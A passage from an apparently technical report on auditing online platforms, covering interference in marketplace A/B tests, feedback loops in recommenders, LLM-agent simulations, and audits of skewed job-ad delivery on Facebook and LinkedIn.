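| Treated viewers | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Untreated viewers | 25 | 25 | 50 |

In this table, treated creators gain five views among treated viewers, all of them taken from untreated creators. A test on creators alone would miss this competition.

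The standard way to combine the four numbers into one estimate is to scale up the views from treated pairs to represent the whole site, do the same for the remaining pairs, and subtract the second total from the first. That gives 30 × 4 = 120 views against 70 × 4/3 ≈ 93, a gain of 27 views when the true gain is zero. *The Double Diagonal Estimator* (Chawla and Syrgkanis, 2026) proves that the standard estimate also overstates small positive effects in a model of a booking market, and proposes an alternative that understates them. An auditor who trusted the model could report both estimates and expect the true effect to lie between them. With half of the listings treated, the alternative has the smaller bias unless booking nothing is more than about 2.3 times as attractive as booking on the platform.

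Analyses of these designs usually need to assume some limit on how interference spreads. *Causal inference in two-sided randomization designs* (2026) assumes that the outcome for a buyer and a seller depends only on whether that pair is treated, the share of the buyer's other pairs that are treated, and the share of the seller's other pairs that are treated. This assumption fails if one seller's popularity changes how the platform ranks everyone.

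### Splitting the budget

Another approach is to build two separate markets and apply the change to only one. This works well for advertising because money is easy to divide. Suppose an advertiser has $100 and pays $10 each time an ad appears, enough for ten appearances. A new algorithm that finds better matches runs for half of the users. It may account for seven of the ten appearances and the old algorithm for three, which looks like a large improvement. But the advertiser can't spend more than $100, so switching everyone to the new algorithm wouldn't raise the platform's revenue.

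*Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (Liu, Mao and Kang, 2020) describes LinkedIn's solution, which randomly divides users into two halves and gives each half its own copy of every advertising campaign, with half the original budget. In the example, each algorithm has a budget of $50, which buys five appearances.

In LinkedIn's tests, ignoring the competition for budgets typically overstated effects by one to two times. The published version, *Trustworthy and Powerful Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2021), reports that the bias can reach 230 percent of the effect size, which would make a true gain of 1 percent look like 3.3 percent. Budget splitting was also far more sensitive than the alternatives. For an effect that it would detect 80 percent of the time, a switchback test detected it about 5 percent of the time, which is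 no better than the switchback's false-alarm rate.

Budget splitting assumes that a half-sized market with half-sized budgets behaves like the full one. Liu and colleagues consider this assumption safe with millions of users. Liao, Kroer and colleagues warn in *Interference Among First-Price Pacing Equilibria* (2025) that performance may suffer if the budgets in each arm become too small. The method is still spreading, and Zalando, a fashion retailer, describes its version in *Scaling Reliable Experimentation in a Two-Sided AdTech Marketplace* (2026).

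### What a split catalogue costs

A viewer who can see only half of a video catalogue may miss the video they would have liked best, whereas half of an ad budget can still buy half as many ads. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from Snap, measured this loss on a large short-video platform. The study isolated groups of viewers so that each group saw exploratory content only from its own group of creators. Exploratory content means new or little-seen posts from creators with whom the viewer has no connection. Every arm used the same ranking policy, so any difference between arms had to come from the design or from chance.

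The reference arm had 10 percent of viewers and 70 percent of creators. A second arm had the same share of viewers but only 10 percent of creators, and a third had 2 percent of each. The experiment ran for two months, and these figures come from one week late in the run:

| Exploratory content, compared with the reference arm | 10% of viewers, 10% of creators | 2% of viewers, 2% of creators |
|---|---|---|
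| Stories viewed | −1.2% | −7.6% |
| Viewing time | −12.3% | −29.8% |
| Views of at least 10 seconds | −16.7% | −38.5% |
| Stories completed | −19.0% | −41.8% |

People opened nearly as many stories in the 10 percent arm but spent less time on them, as we would expect if the stories suited them less. They also spent slightly more time on established content, whose supply the experiment hadn't reduced, so losses across the whole feed were about a tenth as large. But tests of new creators usually measure exploratory content, where the experiment's design alone can produce a change as large as a typical treatment effect.

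Creators were affected too. Those in the two small isolated cells posted 2.4 and 3.6 percent less than creators with access to 70 percent of the audience, although nobody had changed the ranking policy.

### Why a bigger platform may not help

Ten percent of an enormous catalogue is still enormous, so it seems that a large platform should hardly notice the loss. Shen and colleagues show that this depends on how rare excellent matches are. Let n be the number of items that could suit a viewer and p the share that remains after isolation. If the system always shows the best match, the loss is

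L(p) = 1 − E[best of pn items] / E[best of n items]

where E is the average over random draws of match quality. Here is the loss from keeping a tenth of the catalogue under three assumptions about quality:

| Distribution of match quality | 1,000 items cut to 100 | 1,000,000 items cut to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.9% | less than 0.001% |
| Exponential | 31% | 16% |
| Power law with index 10 | 21% | 21% |

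If quality has a ceiling, even the smaller catalogue contains something close to it. If quality follows an exponential distribution, a larger catalogue may always contain something better, but the gain shrinks relative to what the viewer already has. Under a power law, making the catalogue ten times larger improves the expected best match by about the same percentage, whatever its starting size. Keeping only a fraction p of the catalogue then reduces the expected best match by a proportion of about 1 − p^(1/α), where α is the power-law index.

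We can't tell from Snap's data which distribution is right. The 10 percent arm implied an α between about 9 and 15 for the deeper measures of engagement. Shen and colleagues used those values to predict the result of a separate experiment, which removed a different random tenth of the whole catalogue for each viewer. They predicted a 0.7 percent loss of viewing time, and the experiment found a loss of 1.2 percent, plus or minus 0.7. The prediction falls within that range, but many other predictions would too. In the 2 percent cell, the formula predicted a loss of 21 percent, but the actual loss was 30 percent.

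A larger platform would help little even if the distribution were lognormal rather than a power law, and the two are hard to tell apart in data. Under a lognormal distribution, a hundredfold increase in the catalogue would only reduce a 19 percent loss of completions to about 17 percent.

When both arms contain equally small shares of the platform's viewers and creators, most of the loss cancels out when they are compared. But the result describes a poorer version of the platform and may not apply to the full platform if the treatment works differently there. For example, a boost for new creators could look less effective than it is if viewers in the test have few good new creators to discover. By the paper's formula, keeping the loss of viewing time below 5 percent would require 47 percent of viewers and creators in each arm. The same limit for completions would require about 62 percent,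 which is impossible with two arms.

### Two arms that train one model

Even arms that don't compete for items can affect each other if the platform trains both on the same data. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports signs of this in a recommender that served millions of people. The platform promoted recently published content in a random quarter of countries. Viewing of new content also rose in untreated countries, most of all where people watched the same things as people in the treated ones. The shared model probably learned from treated users' clicks which new items were good, then recommended them everywhere.

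The evidence is a correlation between countries, which Brennan and colleagues don't consider fully rigorous. Countries with similar tastes might have followed the same trend anyway. But such a trend should also have appeared among the treated countries, where the correlation was close to zero.

In their simplest model, with half of the users in each arm, the bias in the estimated effect of a new algorithm is

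Bias ≈ w(γ₀ − γ₁)

where w is how strongly other users' data influences a user's recommendations, γ₀ is the value of the data that the old algorithm generates, and γ₁ is the value of the data from the new one. If the old algorithm tries out more items, its data is worth more, and the new algorithm benefits without bearing the cost. Randomising by cluster leaves only the influence that crosses cluster boundaries.

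The platform can instead train each arm on its own data. But each model then learns from less data, which may hurt one algorithm more than the other and create a new bias. In a simulation with 100 users, separating both the data and the items reduced bias the most at the main setting, and clustering reduced it the least. Ordinary tests sometimes overestimated how often people accepted an algorithm's recommendations by nearly a factor of ten.

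### When the test picks the wrong winner

A company may not mind a biased estimate if it still favors the better algorithm. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) works out when this happens. Its running example is a website that recommends cleaning companies and learns from customers' ratings.

Suppose company A satisfies 60 percent of customers and company B satisfies 80 percent. A "greedy" algorithm tries each company once, then always recommends the one with the higher average rating. There is a 12 percent chance that A satisfies its first customer and B does not. B's average is then zero, and A's will always be above zero because of that first customer, so the algorithm recommends A forever. Over 10,000 customers, this leaves about 2,000 more people dissatisfied than recommending B would.

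Now suppose the site tests the greedy algorithm against one that occasionally recommends a company at random, and both learn from all the ratings. The random recommendations soon show that B is better, and the greedy algorithm switches to B. The other algorithm still sends some customers to A to keep learning. The greedy algorithm therefore wins the test, although it would do much worse if the site used it for everyone.

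Li and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total shortfall compared with always recommending the best company. On its own, the greedy algorithm has expected regret that grows in proportion to the number of customers, T. When it shares data with a well-tuned exploring algorithm, its regret stays below a fixed limit, while the exploring algorithm's regret still grows with log T. The test wrongly favors the greedy algorithm because that algorithm explores too little on its own, and the shared data makes up for this during the test.

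If the worse algorithm explores too much, the test still identifies the better one. An algorithm that sends every fifth customer to a random company keeps doing so no matter how much data it has, so its weakness also shows up in the test.

Companies usually launch a change by giving the apparent winner a larger share of users in steps, and the paper also suggests watching the average result across all users as they do this. If that average falls, the apparent winner probably depended on the other algorithm's exploration. The proofs cover standard learning algorithms with options whose quality never changes, so in a real feed this check can suggest a problem but can't prove or rule one out.

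### Choosing a design, and who can run it

No design is best everywhere. Shekhar and Howard scored six designs on public datasets with simulated interference added. Ordinary user randomisation scored best on an advertising dataset, switchbacks on one recommendation dataset and cluster randomisation on another. The scores depend on how heavily the evaluator weights bias, precision and cost, and on which kinds of interference they think plausible.

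Outsiders can use browser extensions to randomise viewers, but they reach too few viewers to affect creators. They could also work with sellers. For instance, they could ask all the cooperating hosts in some towns to change their photographs, or switch an advertiser's campaign on and off at random. These experiments would measure how the platform responds to a change in the items under the same ranking rule.

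An experiment that changes the ranking for both sides, splits budgets or separates training data requires the platform's cooperation. To split budgets, LinkedIn had to route each user's requests to one of two markets, record the experimental arm with every ad event, and give its spending-control software a separate budget for each arm.

Outsiders can simulate such experiments. *Limiting bias from test-control interference in online marketplace experiments*, a 2018 study by David Holtz, built an artificial market from data scraped from Airbnb's site and tested several experimental designs on it. In a simulation, the researcher can treat everyone, observe the true total effect and see how far each design's estimate is from it. But the researcher also has to assume how guests choose between similar homes. This assumption largely determines how strongly the homes compete, which a real experiment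 would have to measure.

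## How can feedback over time be audited?

Few experiments on real users last more than a couple of months, and a feedback loop may take longer to show its effects. Longer experiments would solve only part of the problem, because chance events early in the loop can decide where it ends up.

### Two identical songs

Suppose a site offers two equally good songs, A and B. Each starts with one click, and each new visitor clicks one song, choosing each with probability equal to its share of the clicks so far. The first visitor is equally likely to pick either song. If she picks A, it has two of the three clicks, so the next visitor picks A with probability 2/3.

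The chance that the first two visitors both pick A is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both pick B is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one click each. The same pattern holds for any number of visitors. If n visitors come and k of them pick A, any particular order of their choices has probability

k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!

There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders, so the chance that exactly k visitors pick A is 1/(n + 1), whatever k is. After 100 visitors, a result of 100 to 0 is as likely as 50 to 50. A's share eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

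In a fifth of all histories, one song gets more than 90 percent of the clicks. An auditor who finds such a gap on a real site can't tell from the totals whether the site favoured the leading song or it got ahead by chance. A million more clicks wouldn't help, because they would belong to the same history.

Real bias can be just as hard to see. Suppose the site counts each click on A as 1.1 clicks. A will eventually get nearly all the traffic, but after 10,000 clicks B is still ahead in about 30 percent of runs. An auditor who could rerun the site and note which song was ahead each time would need about 50 runs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the bias.

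In their 2006 Music Lab experiment, Salganik and colleagues assigned each visitor to a music site to one of several parallel worlds, which had the same songs but separate download counts. Visitors saw only the counts from their own world. The same song could do well in one world and badly in another, so its success in any single world was an unreliable guide to its quality.

A platform could copy this design by splitting its users into isolated groups and training a separate ranking for each. Usually, though, auditors have only one history to study, so they have to change something within it or simulate others.

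### A reminder to go to sleep

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a change that one of China's largest short-video platforms made at random. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos, most of them under 30 seconds long, that told viewers it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform boosted these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10 percent of its users. It normally ranks each video by a score that depends on the user, the video and the context. For the reminders, it added a constant:

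Score = f(user, video, context) + b

The boost stopped for each user once a reminder appeared in their feed. The platform serves a typical user about 400 videos a day, so the boost changed at most one video in about 3,200 over the eight days.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. At least one reminder reached 18.5 percent of the treatment group and 2.3 percent of the control group. During the campaign, the treatment group used the app 14.75 percent *more* between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18 percent more overall. Overall use stayed about 1 percent higher for six weeks after the boost ended. Late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week.

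These are averages over the whole treatment group, most of whom never got a reminder. If the boost affected only the people who got a reminder because of it, their late-night use rose by 93 percent during the campaign. That is a surprisingly large effect for one short video, but a fault in the randomisation seems unlikely, because the two groups were nearly identical in the week before and people who never opened the app at night showed no difference.

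### Did the recommender learn from it?

Luo and colleagues think the platform had been showing too little celebrity content to some people who would have liked it. Because those people rarely saw such videos, they rarely reacted to them, and the recommender had little data for correcting its estimate of their tastes. The boost showed them a celebrity's videos. Their reactions became training data, and the recommender kept showing them related videos after the campaign. Luo and colleagues call this forced exploration.

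The strongest evidence for it is that recommendations changed after the boost had ended. Of the platform's 38 video categories, those that had most often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the experiment tended to gain the largest share of the feed, which is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). Live-stream viewing, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, stayed the same. If the celebrities had simply made people like the app more, live-stream viewing should have risen too.

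Other results fit less well. In the eight weeks after the campaign, celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations was surprisingly little changed, rising 0.6 percent in relative terms, from 2.03 to about 2.04 percent of the feed. The share of gaming videos rose by 3.9 percent, and astrology, anime and sports also gained more than celebrities. Perhaps people awake at 3 a.m. watch more games and anime. In that case, reminders that kept people up for any reason would have shifted the mix of videos in this direction, even if the recommender learned nothing about celebrities.

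In almost every category, people also became more likely to watch the videos the platform recommended. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better choices of video within each category, but they accept that they can't fully rule out that people became more willing to engage in general.

Their theory also predicts the largest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the recommender had the most left to learn about them. As predicted, the estimated increase in the celebrity share of recommendations was larger in the two middle groups (1.1 and 1.7 percent) than in the others (0.6 percent or less), but none of the differences between groups was statistically significant.

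The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the boost increased use, but weaker evidence that the recommender's learning caused the increase. The platform could test the role of learning directly by boosting the reminders for two groups and leaving one group's reactions out of the training data. If learning explains the lasting effect, the effect should fade sooner in that group.

Both groups shared one recommender, so the control group's feeds may have shifted in the same direction as the boosted group's. If so, the true effect is larger than the estimate. Luo and colleagues expect this bias to be small because only a tenth of users had the boost.

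### Items the recommender didn't choose

The celebrity videos produced useful data by accident, but a platform can produce such data deliberately by inserting random items into its feeds. Some platforms publish the results. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) analysed one such dataset, KuaiRand, in *When Category Means Move*. For a random share of requests, a short-video platform had replaced one recommended video with one drawn at random from a pool of 7,583.

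Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary recommendations with random insertions for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. On average, people watched 34 percent of a video the recommender had chosen and 13 percent of one inserted at random. A platform that judged its videos by the ordinary logs would greatly overestimate how much of them a random user would watch.

The order of the categories changed less. The rank correlation between the two sets of averages was 0.78, and seven of the top ten categories were the same. Zhang and colleagues attribute about 27 percent of the average gap between the two logs to the recommender showing some videos in a category more often than others. The remaining 73 percent comes from different reactions to the same videos, which could reflect a better-matched audience, a better position or a better moment.

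They also measured the gap for each category over nine days and used it to correct the ordinary logs for the next eight, which reduced the average error from 0.185 to 0.025. A platform may therefore not need to insert random videos all the time, although eight successful days don't show how soon the correction would go out of date.

Random insertions could help the auditor of the two songs. If A has 90 percent of the clicks, the site could show each song alone to a thousand random visitors. If visitors click on both songs equally often, A's lead didn't come from being more appealing. It could still have come from luck or from favouritism by the site, and the auditor could only tell which with more histories or access to the site's software.

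A random video also appears in an otherwise personalised feed, so people's reactions to it don't show how they would respond to an entirely different feed, or what they would like after a year of using one. KuaiRand doesn't record the video's position in the list either, so an auditor can't separate the effect of the video from the effect of its position.

### How a simulation works

A simulation can produce as many histories as the researcher has computing time for. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, use a fairly simple one, which shows the usual steps:

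1. **User model.** The researcher writes a rule for how people choose. Here, each simulated user picks one item at random from a list of 30 and gives it a rating, usually close to 4 out of 5.
2. **Item pool.** The items and the users' starting histories come from four public datasets of films, music and products.
3. **Recommender.** One of eight standard algorithms makes a list for every user. A ninth option lists the most popular items.
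4. **Retraining.** The new ratings go into the data, and the algorithm trains on it again before the next round. There are about 50 rounds.
5. **Outcome measure.** After each round, the researcher records, for example, how many different items appear on anyone's list and how popular they are.
6. **Repeated runs.** The whole process starts again from the beginning, five times in this case, and the researcher averages the results.

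The researcher finds a policy's total effect within the simulated world by running the simulation with and without the policy and comparing the outcomes.

Holzleitner and colleagues found that nearly all the algorithms concentrated recommendations on fewer items over successive rounds. They then tested two methods that re-rank each list to reduce the dominance of popular items. On a film dataset with 96 ratings per user, the methods kept working until the end if the researchers chose a strong setting. On a dataset of product reviews with 35 ratings per user and many more items, they often did little. An exposure audit of the first round alone couldn't have shown whether the methods would keep working.

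Since these users choose at random from their lists, any narrowing comes from the recommender. But choosing at random also means they can't get bored with blockbusters and look for something else.

### Do recommenders make people's choices more alike?

An early simulation study by Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) found that algorithmic confounding "increases homogeneity and decreases utility". Confounding here means the training data reflects past recommendations as well as people's tastes. A recommender that treats every click as a sign of taste can push people towards the same items without making them happier.

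Results from later simulations are more mixed. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) models an online shop and finds that most recommenders concentrate purchases on fewer products. Whether customers become more alike depends on which recommender the shop uses.

In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) vary how much simulated users rely on recommendations. With probability η, a user takes one of 20 recommended items. Otherwise the user chooses independently from a mixture of popular items, past favourites and unfamiliar ones. The simulation starts from real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening histories and covers two years, with the recommender retrained every month.

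At the end of the two years, people who relied more on recommendations generally spread their choices more evenly, especially on Last.fm. But on Amazon, they also bought more of the same products as each other. Under one recommender, the Gini coefficient for inequality between products (maximum 1) rose from 0.71 with no reliance to 0.95 with full reliance. Researchers call this combination the diversity paradox.

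Barlacchi and colleagues argue that the gain for individuals is an illusion, because each person's choices became less even over time at any given level of reliance. They compare the end of a run with its beginning, whereas others compare the ends of different runs. But they report the decline at every level of reliance they ran, including zero, when nobody follows a recommendation and the recommender can't have caused it. The decline in that case could come from the user model, in which people keep returning to past favourites. To isolate the recommender's effect, we have to compare runs with different levels of reliance at the same date, and that comparison favours the recommender on this measure.

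This measure is limited too, because it reflects only how evenly people spread their choices over items they have already bought or played. Someone who buys only coffee and tea, in equal amounts, scores as well as someone who buys a hundred different products once each.

Simulation can also help outsiders infer which recommender a platform used when they know what users did but not what the platform recommended. Guidotti, Donabauer and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recognizing Social Media Recommenders Under Absent Recommendations*, simulate what several candidate recommenders would have shown, then select the one that best predicts users' behaviour. The method picked the right candidate in a test on simulated links between academic co-authors, but on a real platform the true recommender might not be among the candidates.

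### Platforms populated by language models

A language model can make the simulated users' choices in place of a fixed rule. Unlike the AI-run accounts on X, these users are on a simulated platform, so the researcher can change its ranking.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, gave about 5,000 agents the purchase histories of real Amazon customers who had reviewed office products, and about 20,000 agents the histories of customers who had bought toys and games. In each of 15 rounds, every agent picked one of five recommended products, and the recommender then retrained. The study compared two traditional recommenders, which score each product, with two generative ones, which generate a short code for the product they recommend. The table shows the average overlap between two users' lists after the last round, where 0 means no products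 in common and 1 means identical lists.

| Recommender | Type | Office products | Toys and games |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Traditional | 0.223 | 0.050 |
| Mamba4Rec | Traditional | 0.138 | 0.037 |
| TIGER | Generative | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| OneRec | Generative | 0.064 | 0.057 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less likely to make users' feeds alike. The results for office products support this, but OneRec ended with the most overlap on toys and games. With only two recommenders of each type, it is hard to know whether the type or some other feature of the software made the difference. The agents also had to choose one of the five products every time, so they couldn't leave a feed that had become too narrow.

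In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a social network of 500 agents with profiles based on an American election survey. The agents could post, repost and follow each other. Half of each agent's feed came from accounts it followed, and the other half came from other accounts, favouring widely reposted posts. The agents mostly followed others from their own party. A tenth of the posts got 90 percent of the reposts, and strongly partisan agents had slightly more followers.

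They then tested six reforms. Showing posts from other accounts in date order made follower numbers much more equal, cutting the Gini coefficient from 0.83 to 0.51, but it strengthened the link between partisanship and influence. Promoting posts that showed empathy and reasoning weakened that link, but concentrated attention on fewer posts. Showing people more posts from the other party changed almost nothing.

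The result for date order is a little surprising, because the audit of X with AI-run accounts found that polarising posts were less common in the date-ordered feed. The two studies measured different things, so they could both be right. The simulation also shows why repeated runs matter. In four of the five runs without reforms, the correlation between partisanship and followers was between 0.12 and 0.14. In the other it was 0.01, so a researcher who had run only that one would have missed the problem.

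### Does the simulation have to be realistic?

The two songs show how much can depend on the user model. In this table, the songs and the starting clicks stay the same, and only the way visitors choose changes.

| How visitors choose | Song A's share after 10,000 clicks |
|---|---|
| In proportion to past clicks | Anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, equally likely |
| Half in proportion to past clicks, half at random | Within 3 points of 50 percent in about 95 percent of histories |
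| Always the song that is ahead | Almost 0 or almost 100 percent, depending on the first click |

A simulation of popularity therefore has to get the strength of this response about right. It also has to be realistic about how often people find things without the recommender, how much their tastes differ, whether they leave when bored, and how often the platform retrains. The wording of posts matters a great deal for studying whether a ranking spreads hostility, but hardly at all for studying how concentrated sales become.

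A simulation that matches today's totals may still be wrong about what caused them. A few hits and many failures could result from lucky early clicks or from real differences in quality, and a simulation of either could reproduce the same sales chart. The two simulations would predict different results if the site shuffled its ranking, since only hits that owe their success to luck would lose their lead. A better check is whether a simulation can predict the result of a real experiment that its builders didn't use. For search results, auditors could check whether it reproduces the loss of clicks that the Powermeter experiment measured when Google's top result moved down.

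*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a review of the field, finds that researchers have not dealt adequately with validation, and argues that language models may make the problem worse because it is hard to inspect why an agent acted as it did. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that most studies of the question find that simulated people vary less than real ones. This is a particular concern for research on whether recommenders make people alike, since the simulated people may be too alike to begin with.

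Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, show that details that seem irrelevant can greatly change a simulation's results. Their agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The researchers described the same character in a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. Changing the format moved the rate of cooperation by as much as 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2, but by 1 point with another model.

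The effect could be smaller in a social media feed than in a game with fixed payoffs. In a second test, on a simulated social network, Ye and colleagues changed how strongly like-minded agents were connected and which agents had the most connections. These changes shifted their measures of polarisation. This result is less troubling, because we would expect such changes to matter among real people too.

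Researchers who build these simulations reply that they aren't trying to forecast. Larooij and Törnberg say they want a minimal platform that reproduces well-known patterns, so they can look for the mechanisms behind them. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), Li, Wertz and colleagues offer simulation as a way to compare designs before paying for trials on people. They tested three ways of getting 13,835 agents to engage with verified news. Moving the news up the feed worked better than adding more of it or attaching a celebrity's name.

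This is a good defence of searching for mechanisms. A simulation that produces echo chambers without an elaborate algorithm proves that they can arise that way, even if its agents are unlike people in other respects. It is a weaker defence of comparing policies because, as with the AI-run accounts on X, errors in the user model don't necessarily cancel out. In the table, ranking songs by past clicks creates enormous inequality under one user model and almost none under another, compared with showing them in random order. Ye and colleagues accordingly ask for the strictest checks when researchers use a simulation to evaluate a policy.

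The direction of an effect may be more reliable than its size. For example, ranking by past clicks doesn't make the two songs more equal under any of the three user models. A researcher could repeat each comparison with several user models, language models and ways of describing the agents, then report only the conclusions that hold in every version. Screening could still exclude good designs, because a design that fails in the simulation may never be tried on people. If a bad design passes, the trial on people will reveal the mistake.

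### What people learn to post

Most of these simulations start with a fixed catalogue, but in reality people notice which of their posts do well and write more like them. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that engagement ranking rewards some messages and so gradually changes what is available to see. A feed could do serious damage this way even if it had no measurable short-term effect on its readers' opinions.

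Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, in *Ranking for engagement*, model a related loop, in which users' behaviour affects what the ranking makes visible, which in turn affects their behaviour. In their model, giving more weight to likes and reshares increases misinformation. Both papers show how the damage could happen, but not how large it is on a real platform.

A small effect on writers could become large before an experiment on readers detected it. Suppose 10 percent of new posts are hostile, and the odds that a new post is hostile rise by 5 percent each week because hostile posts get more attention. The hostile share would reach 13.5 percent after seven weeks and 58 percent after a year. An experiment on a few readers would miss this change because the treatment and control groups draw on the same pool of posts.

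Some evidence suggests that creators respond to their audience. In Snap's experiment with isolated groups, creators who could reach fewer viewers posted slightly less. But that result is about how much people post, while Clementson's argument is about what they post. A platform could test the argument by giving randomly chosen posts some extra viewers and checking whether their creators go on to post more of the same kind. To measure the total effect, the platform would have to change the ranking for a whole country or language community and wait months.

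Outsiders can at least take regular samples of both what people post and what the feed shows, to track how each changes. A single comparison of the two could miss the ranking's effect on what people write. If 58 percent of all posts are hostile and 58 percent of posts in the ranked feed are hostile, the comparison will find no amplification, even if the ranking led people to write hostile posts.

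## How are job ads and hiring lists audited?

A platform that shows driving jobs mainly to men affects who applies, and so who gets hired, without turning anyone down. People don't know which job ads they never saw, and one missed ad would prove little, since most people miss most ads. Auditors therefore compare the groups of people who see different ads.

### How an ad finds its viewers

An advertiser on Facebook writes an ad, chooses who may see it, and sets a budget and a goal, such as clicks. Whenever someone in that audience has room for an ad on their screen, the platform runs an auction among the ads aimed at them. The ad with the highest total value wins. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta, Facebook's owner, uses:

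Total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely this person is to do what the advertiser wants. Meta usually chooses the bid too, within the advertiser's budget.

Suppose an advertiser bids $2 per click on an ad for drivers, and Meta predicts that 2.1 percent of men and 1.9 percent of women would click on it. Ignoring ad quality, the ad is worth 4.2 cents in an auction for a man and 3.8 cents in one for a woman. If the highest competing bid is always worth 4 cents, only men see the ad. Competing bids vary, so the split is rarely that extreme, but an auction can turn a small difference in predictions into a large difference in who sees the ad.

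### Eleven jobs, one audience

For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads to test whether delivery is skewed when the advertiser's targeting is neutral. They targeted ads for 11 kinds of job at the same audience, at the same time and with the same budget, using five different pictures for each job. The users who saw the lumber ads were about 90 percent male and 72 percent white. Those who saw the supermarket cashier ads were 85 percent women, and those who saw the taxi ads were 75 percent Black.

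Because the ads ran side by side, they faced the same competition from other advertisers. But competition alone can skew delivery. When Ali and colleagues ran identical ads on budgets from $1 to $50 a day, men's share of the audience fell from over 55 percent to under 45 percent as the budget rose, probably because women cost more to reach.

Facebook reports viewers' gender and region but not their race. Ali and colleagues therefore uploaded a list of white voters from some parts of North Carolina and Black voters from others, so that a viewer's region indicated their race. But people in different regions may want different jobs. To control for regional differences in the housing ads, they reran each ad with the regions swapped, and still found audiences ranging from 51 to 72 percent Black. They didn't swap the regions for the job ads, so some of the racial skew there could be regional. The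 gender figures aren't affected, because Facebook reports gender directly.

The skew appeared as soon as the ads started running, before many people could have reacted to them. To test whether software was classifying the pictures, the researchers made stereotypically male and female images 98 percent transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Across all US users, the audience for the "male" squares was still about 60 percent men, compared with about 45 percent for the "female" ones. Viewers couldn't have caused that difference, so Facebook must have been classifying the images automatically.

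### Separating skew from qualifications

A platform could reply that more men than women are qualified lumberjacks. US employment law lets advertisers favour people who meet a job's genuine requirements, although it isn't clear how far that law applies to ad platforms. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, therefore compared pairs of jobs with similar requirements but different workforces:

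| Job | Employer with more men | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (over half are women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (18% women in car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% women in jewellery shops) |

Both ads in a pair ran at the same time to the same audience, which was roughly half women. If the platform considered only qualifications, women should make up about the same share of viewers for each ad. The test statistic is

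Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where s₁ and s₂ are the shares of women among the n₁ and n₂ viewings of the two ads, and s is the share for both ads together. A value beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as significant at the 5 percent level.

The researchers ran each pair of ads on three audiences, on both Facebook and LinkedIn. On Facebook, all nine comparisons were significant, and the skew followed the existing workforces. On LinkedIn, one of the nine was significant, but it barely passed the threshold and, according to the paper, went against the expected direction. Nine tests of a neutral system would produce at least one significant result 37 percent of the time.

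The evidence that LinkedIn's ad delivery isn't skewed by gender is weaker than the evidence that Facebook's is. In one LinkedIn trial, women accounted for 49.2 percent of views of the Domino's job ad and 54.5 percent of views of the Instacart one, counting only viewers whose gender the researchers could infer. The difference isn't statistically significant (Z = 1.6), but its confidence interval runs from −1 to +12 percentage points, so the trial could have missed a fairly large skew.

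Advertisers may cause part of the skew by asking for clicks or applications, which leads the platform to look for people who are likely to respond. When Imana and colleagues asked Facebook to show the ads to as many people as possible instead, the gaps shrank. But they remained statistically significant in at least two of the three trials for each job, so the advertiser's goal doesn't explain all of the skew.

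Women may be more interested in Instacart than in Domino's, and the design doesn't rule this out. It shows only that the skew has some cause other than qualifications. The comparison also can't detect a bias that affects both ads equally. If Facebook had shown both driving jobs to audiences that were 80 percent male, Z would have been zero.

### A court-ordered remedy

The US housing department charged Facebook with discrimination in March 2019, over both its ad targeting options and its delivery of housing ads. ProPublica had reported years earlier that advertisers could exclude African Americans from seeing housing ads. The case ended in the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) with Meta, which denied wrongdoing. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build a variance reduction system for housing ads.

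The system compares two groups of people. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days, weighted by how many ads they saw. The actual audience is everyone in that group who sees the housing ad. For each ad, the variance is

Variance = ½ × (|e₁ − d₁| + |e₂ − d₂| + …)

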